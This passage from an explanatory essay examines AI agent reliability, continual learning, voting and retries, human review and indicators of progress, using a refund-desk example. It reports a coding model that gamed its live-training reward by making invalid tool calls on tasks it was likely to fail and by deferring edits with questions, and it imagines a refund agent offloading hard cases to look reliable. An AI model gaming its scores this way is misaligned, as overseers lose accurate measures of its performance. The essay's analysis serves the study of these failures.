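Written memory condenses this further. The agent or a member of staff writes lessons in a file, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The notes are easy to keep, and staff can read them and delete wrong ones. But a note preserves only what its writer thought to include and could put into words. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the session summary left out the reason for it.

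Retrieval allows a larger archive. The harness searches thousands of notes and shows the model the ten or so that look most relevant to the current task. But the agent misses any note that the search fails to connect with the task. If the wholesale customer writes from a private email address, the search may not find the note about the 60 days.

Fine-tuning for one customer changes the model's weights. The developer trains a copy of the model on the shop's records, often adjusting only a small set of added weights. Karpathy suggested that each person might eventually have such a set. Fine-tuning can capture habits that nobody could write down, such as a house style. However, it needs far more examples than a clerk does, and the shop has to repeat it when it moves to a new model.

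The most ambitious substitute is to keep retraining the model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the model's weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

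In a live comparison, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If the 3.13% is a relative change, cutting these messages tenfold would take about 70 such improvements. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete model in a similar way. That model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones.

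All users get the same retrained model, so the method is good at removing failures that many of them share. A clerk can learn the 60-day rule from a single complaint, but a rule that matters at one company has little effect among billions of tokens, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy enough to need large batches. They are only exploring versions for particular organisations.

### Forgetting, and testing a moving target

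A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that improves its performance on one task can worsen it on another. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. If a shop trains its agent on 500 corrected product exchanges, the agent might handle exchanges well but start treating ordinary returns as exchanges.

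Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, by penalising changes to important weights, or by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. They still have to check whether the method worked, and frequent updates leave little time for that. A shop that received a new version every five hours would process about 200 refunds with each one, far short of the 3,000 error-free runs needed to show 99.9% reliability. Results from the previous version provide some evidence about the new one, but they are misleading if the new version has forgotten something. If 1,000 shops each had their own weights, somebody would have to test 1,000 models.

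Live training also rewards any behaviour that happens to score well. Cursor originally discarded examples in which its model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor found and fixed both problems. A refund agent with a similar flaw in its scoring might learn to pass every difficult customer to a clerk, which would make its measured failure rate misleadingly low.

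### Experiments on repeated work

The cleanest way to measure learning is to run the same agent on the same problems with and without its earlier experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this in six fields, including coding, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and earns a higher score for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the benchmark renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

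If $\bar r_\text{with}$ and $\bar r_\text{without}$ are the average scores with and without experience and $r_\text{max}$ is the highest possible score, the gain is

$$\frac{\bar r_\text{with} - \bar r_\text{without}}{r_\text{max} - \bar r_\text{without}}.$$

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4%. If the shortfall from a perfect score were a failure rate, that would be about an eighth of a nine. With GPT-5.4, the gain was 20.1% with the full history, 20.2% with retrieval, 7.8% with a notepad and 8.6% with an automatically maintained playbook. Agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The sequences had only tens of problems, and none of the systems changed its weights.

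More recent models do better in a simpler setting. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Agents and people played each game five or ten times. The learning gain in the table is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three, with scores scaled to be comparable across games.

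| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3, full history in context | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Kimi K3, no memory between rounds | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Top-scoring human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

The two Kimi rows show that nearly all of that model's improvement depended on memory. The first three models, which had a more flexible harness that let them reread their records and run calculations, improved about as much as the best people did. This is strong evidence against the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn from experience, at least over ten rounds with a clear score at the end of each.

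Their learning had limits that would matter in a shop. Some agents stopped exploring once they had a strategy that partly worked. In a game about combining ingredients, one agent saw one combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A false rule like that in a refund agent's notes would create a new local failure.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42% of the assignments with one attempt at each, and 48% with feedback and a second attempt. In that second run, its pass rates on the assignments it reached, from first to fifth, were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, with no steady improvement. But the assignments are designed to get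 harder, and the researchers did not run the agent with its memory wiped between tasks for comparison, so the lack of improvement could reflect poor learning or just harder assignments.

Forecasts for a full solution differ. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied with even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that automated AI research would speed up the search for a method. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem. He expects partial versions first and human-level learning after another five to ten years.

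### Replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that agents may not need to learn on the job. He argued that training gives them broader knowledge than any person has, and that a million tokens of context amounts to days or weeks of human reading. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that programmers have an unusual advantage, because the codebase records much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei replied that this supports his view, because it means reading can replace months of learning when the knowledge is available.

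Amodei has a product to sell, but the experiments with full histories give his view some support. How widely his view applies depends on how much of a workplace's knowledge an agent can find. He suggested that an AI video editor could study Patel's past episodes, look through the history of edits and question the staff. At the returns desk, old emails would probably show the wholesale customer's 60 days, but they wouldn't include a promise that the manager made over the phone.

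Greenblatt, in a comment on the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that most agents were failing for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. In software engineering, he said, they couldn't match what people did in three hours, too short a time for on-the-job learning to explain much. He also thought human learning at work might resemble reinforcement learning, in that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust. On this view, AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking.

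Software has a clear advantage over employees because one fix can reach every copy. If 1,000 shops use the same payment system and one agent discovers how the system misreports split payments, a single update can remove the failure everywhere, whereas 1,000 clerks would each have to discover the problem themselves. Patel expects this advantage to make AI that learns on the job enormously powerful. But he also expects diminishing returns, possibly following a power law in the number of deployed copies, because the first thousand agents in a line of work will encounter most of what there is to learn.

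METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, so a long horizon is weak evidence that an agent can replace an experienced employee. But newcomers on a long project spend part of their time learning how the workplace operates, so an agent that can handle projects of several weeks might also learn this during the project. It would have to learn everything again for the next project unless it kept good notes.

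### Finding the main cause

A shop could test Patel's explanation fairly cheaply by collecting 200 of the agent's failures and asking an experienced clerk to write down any local rule that would have prevented each one. The agent would then handle new refunds governed by the same rules, half with the clerk's notes and half without. If the notes removed most of the failures, missing local knowledge would be the main cause, but if the agent kept failing even with the notes, the cause would lie elsewhere.

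That test wouldn't show whether the weights have to change. To find out, the shop would need to run three versions of one agent for several months and compare them with newly hired clerks who had the same documents. One version would have no memory, one would keep notes, and one would have its weights regularly retrained. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents with and without earlier experience over sequences of 100 tasks, but the shop handles ten times that many in a day.

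If Patel is right, the clerks and the agents should start roughly level, and the clerks should pull ahead month by month. Notes should close little of the gap, and retraining should close much more of it. If notes close most of it, Amodei is right that existing methods are enough. If the clerks are far ahead on the first morning and the gap is no wider six months later, the agents' main problem isn't a failure to learn on the job.

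## Getting dependable work from undependable agents

A company can make its process more reliable without waiting for a more reliable agent. Checks, repeated attempts and changes to the job can all make the system fail less often than the agent would alone. How much these safeguards help depends mainly on whether they fail on the same cases as the agent.

### Checks, votes and retries

Suppose the refund agent gets 100 of the day's 1,000 refunds wrong, and a separate program checks each one before the shop pays. If the checker catches 90% of the errors, ten wrong refunds get through, and the undetected failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. The shop has gained a nine of reliability without improving the agent, but clerks have to sort out every refund the checker stops. If the checker also stops 5% of the 900 correct refunds by mistake, the clerks have 135 cases a day.

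Voting needs no separate checker. The agent works out each refund three times without paying anything, and the shop pays whatever at least two attempts agree on. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of error, and wrong attempts always agree with one another (the worst case), the vote goes wrong with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. An agent that errs 1% of the time would get down to 0.03%, so voting helps good agents most. An agent that is usually wrong does even worse with voting.

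If a test can recognise a correct result, the agent can retry until a result passes. Three independent attempts all fail only 0.1% of the time. The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence. There, half of the agent's failures come from refunds it gets wrong every time, perhaps because it doesn't know a local rule.

| Method | Failure rate if errors are independent | Failure rate if 5% of refunds go wrong on every attempt |
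|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Up to three attempts against a perfect test | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The last column never falls below 5%, however many attempts the agent makes. A perfect test at least identifies the refunds that keep failing, so the shop can give them to a clerk, but with a vote the shop pays those refunds.

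Real failures look more like the last column. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed attempts at mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B, a small, fairly old model that solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding another model helped less than one might hope, because it tended to fail on the same problems.

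A test that passes wrong results sets a ceiling of its own. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the test passes a share $\tau$ of correct results and a share *f* of wrong ones. With unlimited retries, the chance that the accepted result is correct is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

If an agent succeeds on 30% of its tries, and a test passes every correct result but also 10% of the wrong ones, then 81% of the results that pass are correct. With a perfect test, ten independent tries would produce a correct result 97% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) warned that unit tests and model judges both let wrong solutions through.

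Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking a majority vote among judges on that test lowered the best precision that retries could reach, because it increased acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more than acceptance of correct ones. Majority voting did not lower that precision on a set of science questions.

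A mix of models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, which suggests that voting may help less as models improve. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, though, because good models that agreed on the right answer would be marked wrong together.

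*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models must have contributed to the vote's poor result, and a business would do better to poll only its best models.

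### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how reliable voting can make a model when conditions suit it. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing them all correctly.

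The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance of completing *s* steps with a lead of *k* votes is

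$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more than ten times as many model calls. The run needed over three million model calls, and every move was correct.

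Shared errors appeared even in this uniform task. The model made mistakes far more often on some positions than on others, and one position needed 18 rounds of voting. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and badly formatted ones tended to contain confused reasoning. The system therefore discarded both kinds instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

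Few jobs divide into steps as cleanly as this puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy in advance, each step had one correct answer, and a program could compare answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle; their aim was to test whether models can follow instructions for a very long time. At the returns desk, somebody first has to work out what the steps are. If the plan doesn't include checking whether the customer paid with two cards, every vote can be unanimous and the refund still wrong. Three good letters refusing a refund will also differ in wording, so the system would need another model to decide whether they agree.

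The researchers have begun to let agents divide the task themselves, and early results on multiplying large numbers are promising. They have not settled which important problems are hard to divide this way. Their experiment is good evidence that small random errors needn't stop a long task, but it provides little evidence about failures caused by a wrong plan or an unfamiliar case.

### Changing the work

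Most companies make agents dependable by giving them easier jobs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on 86 surveyed systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order of the stages.

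A shop could start by giving its agent only ordinary returns. It could also replace free-text emails with a form that has a field for the order number and a list of reasons to choose from, which would prevent many misunderstandings.

Ordinary code can take over the routine steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of ten-step refunds. If code does eight of those steps practically without error, the completion rate rises to 98%, a gain of 0.7 nines.

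Saving progress reduces the work lost to each failure. Suppose the same agent does 100-step jobs. If it has to start again whenever a check at the end finds a mistake, it takes about 273 steps on average to finish a job. If the system checks and saves the work after every ten steps, the average falls to about 111.

Limited permissions and reversible actions reduce the harm from an agent's failures but don't prevent the failures. One team in the survey built an agent that diagnoses faults in online services but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy of the system, or give the agent only the access rights of the employee using it. The shop could cap automatic refunds at $100 and hold payments for an hour so staff can cancel them.

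Such precautions are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that its customers' agents took through software tools. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited information about each customer's system. A rate of 0.8% is one action in 125, and an agent working all day could easily take that many actions.

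To decide which outputs people should review, some teams have a model score its confidence in each one. They send low-confidence cases to experts and spot-check some of the others. This works only as well as the scores separate good results from bad ones, and agents' own confidence ratings do that rather poorly.

Deployed agents seem to be worth the effort. Of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the same work, 83% preferred the agent, and some teams said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than staff. However, these are the builders' own reports, and Pan and colleagues deliberately studied systems that had reached users, so the results can't show how often the same precautions failed elsewhere. The survey also predates most of the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy described. Between October 2025 and January 2026,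 the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

Redesign can also delay the benefits of better models. Teams fit their instructions and workflows to one model's behavior, and a newer model can break them, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. These companies get less from each model improvement than one would expect from benchmarks.

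### When review becomes the limit

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before they go in). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. Part of this increase would have happened anyway. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46, but they are more certain that it raised output than by how much.

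Human review didn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. By a rough calculation from these figures, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

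The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This supports the view that companies can take people out of much of the checking. But these measures mostly capture faults that somebody notices soon, so faults as rare as those Adams found at IBM wouldn't show up in them. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

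*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI research projects. Across 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, human review generally declined as signs of AI-written code became more common. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. Reviewers also made fewer comments per line on code with no trace of AI.

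### Watching for rare failures

Finding each error costs more as errors become rarer. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes, or $2 of wages, to check a refund. If 10% of refunds are wrong, the shop pays $20 for each error the clerk finds. If 0.1% are wrong, it pays $2,000, and the clerk spends about 83 hours checking refunds per error. Unless the average error costs more than $2,000, the shop should check only large or unusual refunds.

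People who review an agent's work may stop checking carefully if they rarely see an error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's requests to run commands. Partway through, the researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

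Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers' own code was not at risk, which probably made them less careful. Real users approve 97% of such requests, though most of the requests are harmless. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so people seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

The results also show how little a second safeguard can add. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Putting a person behind the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, or to 90.5% if the person's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

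In Anthropic's data from early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way is probably a better use of attention than approving every step, but it catches only problems that the user can see while the agent is working.

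### Where the tail goes

Redesigning work around agents may only move the long tail of difficult cases to other people, but that tail matters little to the decision to start using agents. A shop can automate ordinary returns while clerks handle exchanges, just as Waymo opened in restricted areas with remote staff and the post office sent unreadable addresses to encoding centres.

The tail matters much more for how much human work remains. Suppose the agent handles 900 of the 1,000 daily refunds and passes the other 100 to clerks. If those cases take three times as long as ordinary ones, the clerks still have a quarter of their former workload, although they see only a tenth of the refunds. That is a large saving, but to reduce the remaining quarter, the agent has to learn the difficult cases, and how fast it learns them depends on the tail.

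Handover also doesn't help with failures that go unnoticed. If the agent misreads one refund in 1,000 and neither it nor the checker flags the case as uncertain, the clerks never see it. The best protection is a limit that works even when nobody has foreseen the failure. A $100 cap keeps an error small whatever caused it, though it also sends every larger refund to a clerk.

### Who needs few nines

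Anyone who can retry a task at low cost and recognise success can use a very unreliable agent. A programmer who wants a faster sorting routine can run an agent 50 times overnight and keep a version that passes the tests and runs faster than the old one. If each run has an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. The 47 or so failed runs use some computing time, but nobody has to review them.

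The same arithmetic applies to misuse. In one cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model succeeded in three attempts out of ten. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

An attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and doesn't have to repair the damage done by failed attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the 97% figure holds only if failures are independent. If the agent fails against a particular system for the same reason each time, repeating the attack achieves little, as with the mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B almost never solved. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders. But many attackers don't mind which victim they reach and can move on to another system, so even an agent that always fails against seven systems in ten would be useful to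 them.

When an agent gets a refund wrong, the shop can't simply move on to another customer, and it often has no reliable test to catch the mistake. An agent that fails 70% of the time is useless for unattended refunds but may already be good enough for an attacker, so unreliability holds back routine automation much more than misuse.

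## Observations that would tell the two patterns apart

A shop deciding how many clerks to train for 2030 needs to know how quickly an agent's rarest failures will disappear, though it can use the agent for ordinary returns without knowing this. Today's success rates don't show whether the gaps will close smoothly or persist in a long tail, because the two patterns look much alike until an agent is well past 90% reliability. The table ranks seven indicators by how well they separate the two patterns and how soon anyone could measure them.

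| Indicator | Under smooth closure | Under a persistent tail | Reading in late 2026 | Separates the patterns | Earliest useful reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What new models fix and break | Rare failures go as fast as common ones, and few new ones appear | Rare failures survive, or new ones replace them | Mixed, from scattered cases | Well | Next model release |
| 2. Share of failures of a type never seen before | Soon near zero | Falls slowly as the log grows | No suitable log | Fairly well | About three months |
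| 3. Time per nine on a fixed, cleaned task set | Constant | Grows | First nine incomplete | Very well | Two years or more |
| 4. Ratio of 50% horizons to 80% and 99% horizons | Constant | Rises | Rose in 2025, may have fallen since | Moderately | Now for 80%, years for 99% |
| 5. Progress on untrained or uncheckable tasks | Constant lag | Growing lag | Improving at an unknown rate | Moderately | One to two years |
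| 6. Ratio of benchmark to workplace horizons | Constant or falling | Rises | About 33 to 41, perhaps rising | Weakly | About a year |
| 7. Interventions, reviewers, liability and insurance | Interventions keep falling, and firms hand over control | Interventions level off, and firms keep reviewers | Less review, little insurance | Weakly | Several years |

### What each new model fixes and breaks

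When a new model comes out, the shop can run the old and new versions of its agent on the same 1,000 refunds. Suppose the old version fails on 50 and the new one on 30. The new version may have fixed 20 failures and broken nothing, or it may have fixed 45 and broken 25 refunds that the old one got right. The success rate is the same either way, but in the second case 25 of the failures are in places where the shop's clerks had stopped looking for them.

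If each version fixes a share $\varphi$ of the existing failures and breaks a share $\beta$ of the successes, the failure rate changes from one version to the next as

$$F_{v+1} = (1-\varphi)F_v + \beta(1-F_v),$$

and it levels off at $\beta/(\varphi+\beta)$. With half the failures fixed and one success in 1,000 broken each time, it levels off at 0.2%, however many versions follow. For the gap to keep closing, new models also have to break fewer and fewer things.

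The shop should calculate $\varphi$ separately for common and rare types of failure. Of the indicators, this most directly tests whether a better model removes both about equally, as the case for fast progress assumes.

Some apparent fixes and breaks can be due to chance. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, a second run of the same agent will appear to fix about five failures and break about five successes. The shop therefore needs to run each task several times, and should also compare the old version with itself. Changes to the harness can also distort the comparison. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent advance to added tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification. A shop can keep the harness fixed to measure the model alone, or upgrade both to measure what its customers will get.

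In the study by Narayanan and colleagues, newer models improved on some measures and got worse on others, but averages don't show which tasks changed. Because the study ran 15 models on the same tasks, its records could provide a first count of how many tasks newer models began to pass and how many they began to fail.

### Failures of a type never seen before

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a type that isn't yet in the log. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds and fails on 50, and a clerk sorts the failures by type.

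| Type of failure | Times in the log |
|---|---|
| Customer paid with two cards | 12 |
| Exchange recorded as a return | 9 |
| Change of address | 7 |
| Wholesale customer's longer deadline | 5 |
| Discontinued item | 3 |
| Gift card | 2 |
| Expired voucher | 2 |
| Ten other types | 1 each |

If $N$ is the number of failures and $N_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once, the estimate is

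$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{10}{50} = 20\%.$$

To see why this works, let $q_i$ be the share of all failures that belong to type $i$. Type $i$ appears exactly once among $N$ failures with probability $N q_i (1-q_i)^{N-1}$. Summing over all types and dividing by $N$ gives $\sum_i q_i (1-q_i)^{N-1}$, the expected share of failures from types that hadn't appeared in the first $N-1$. The same sum gave the failure rate of an agent that learns each type from a single correction.

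The estimate implies a limit on what the shop can gain by repairing known failures. The agent's failure rate is 0.5%. If the shop fixed all 17 types of failure in the log, about a fifth of the failures would remain, and the rate would fall to 0.1%, a gain of 0.7 nines. Any further gain would have to come from improvements that prevent types of failure nobody has listed.

A single log gives an estimate of how much of the tail is still unseen, and tracking that estimate as the log grows reveals the tail's shape. Fifty failures are too few for firm conclusions, since the 95% interval around the 20% estimate runs from roughly 6% to 34%. At 1,000 refunds a day, the agent produces 500 failures in 100 days. By then, the unseen share would be practically zero if the list of failure types were short, but still about 6% if type frequencies followed a power law with *a* = 2, and about 9% with *a* =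 1.5.

The result also depends on how the clerk defines a type. Hardly any failures are new if "wrong amount" counts as one type, but nearly all are if each bank's cards count separately. A workable rule is that two failures belong to the same type if one repair would prevent both. Engineers also distort the estimate if they fix each type as soon as it appears. No type can then appear twice, so the estimate rises towards 100% even when there are few types. The shop should therefore keep an unrepaired copy of the agent and run it on new cases without paying out.

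Published figures aren't in the right form to distinguish the two patterns. OpenAI reports success rates by kind of task, which doesn't show how many kinds of failure there were. Waymo's recalls name types of failure, but each recall covers many incidents.

### The time between nines

The most direct test is to measure how long agents take to gain each additional nine of reliability on the same tasks. Even at 14 months per nine, comparing the step from 90% to 99% with the step from 99% to 99.9% would take more than two years.

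The tasks also have to stay the same, and developers must not see them. To get a continuous series, researchers have to test each model when it comes out, because old models can be hard to test later. When METR (2026) introduced its enlarged task suite in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed substantial changes to the software that connects them to tools.

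No leading agent in Narayanan's study has reached the first nine (90% reliability) on the cleaned airline tasks in τ-bench, so such a comparison isn't yet possible there. GPT-5.5 still failed about a fifth of the time.

### Horizons at higher success rates

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rose from 4.3 for Claude Opus 4 to 10.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, as we would expect if the tail persists. But it was only about 4 for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, based on Marcus's figure of about 16 hours at 50% and the four hours at 80% in Naam's account of METR's chart. The true ratio may be higher, because 16 hours is at the limit of what METR's suite could measure. The Opus figures also come from an older suite, so the ratios may not be directly comparable.

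Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a model performs reliably, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He also points out that a model can reach 50% success even on METR's hardest tasks and still have plenty of room to improve before it reaches 80% or 95%. METR's existing tasks could therefore remain useful for this indicator after they stop being useful for the headline figure.

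The errors in human times that ErnestScribbler studied matter little here, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor cancels out of the ratio, as it does out of the doubling time. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a bigger problem, because many 80% and 99% horizons fall inside it. He recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots of how well they fit the tasks. METR also skips some releases for lack of capacity, which leaves gaps in the series.

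### Work that training doesn't reach

If gains in reliability on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that require judgment, agents should improve at similar rates on both, with judgment tasks behind by a steady gap. If the gains don't carry over, the gap should grow.

Early results from METR's evaluation-design task show progress on work that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. However, two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

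Judges' standards may drift as they get used to better work. To prevent this, they could grade old and new agents' answers blind, mixed together with human answers. Tasks also stop being ones that agents haven't been trained on once developers write rubrics for them. METR (2026) used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tests of Opus 5.5 before its release, and a developer could easily train on something similar. Researchers would need to keep some kinds of task entirely private, because hiding individual questions wouldn't be enough.

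### Benchmarks compared with the workplace

What matters here is whether Naam's ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are growing, since a constant ratio only means a delay.

OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. By Naam's rule that five points double the 80% horizon, the benchmark horizon doubles about every 3.7 months. The 80% horizon reconstructed from OpenAI's workplace figures doubled only about every 18 months. If both rates held for another year, the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the workplace horizon would grow roughly sixfold, from 33 to about 200, which should be visible even in poor data.

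But small changes in the success rates or the mix of tasks would shift the reconstructed workplace rate a lot.

### Reviewers, liability and insurance

Human interventions per hour of agent work would be a good measure of reliability if people intervened only when they had to. The work done by OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to the same Russian report. A researcher who works eight hours now has at most about ten minutes to supervise each hour of agent work, down from up to two hours. The agents still fail on more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so less supervision is weak evidence of greater reliability.

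A better count of human interventions would cover one kind of work and include only interventions that changed the result. If the reliability gaps close smoothly, this count should fall each year by the same factor as the failure rate. If the gaps persist in a long tail, the count would level off while people kept handling the same sort of unusual case.

Companies' decisions are slower to change and harder to interpret. Managers may remove reviewers because reviewing is expensive, or keep them because a regulator insists. After Claude Mythos Preview's results came out, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argued that a new autonomy record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. But the software company whose share of human-reviewed code fell from 89% to 68% didn't wait for proof of high reliability.

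Companies often have little choice about accepting legal liability for the mistakes of the AI they use. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about bereavement fares from its website chatbot, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A developer would show more confidence in its agent by accepting liability for the agent's mistakes at a customer's business.

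Insurers have reason to estimate rare losses carefully. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by AI systems performing worse than expected. Later that year, several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Refusal to insure doesn't prove that the tail persists, because if 10,000 shops use one model, a single fault can produce 10,000 claims at once, which is dangerous for an insurer even if the fault is very unlikely. Premiums for the same cover over several years would be more informative than whether cover exists.

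### A study that could start now

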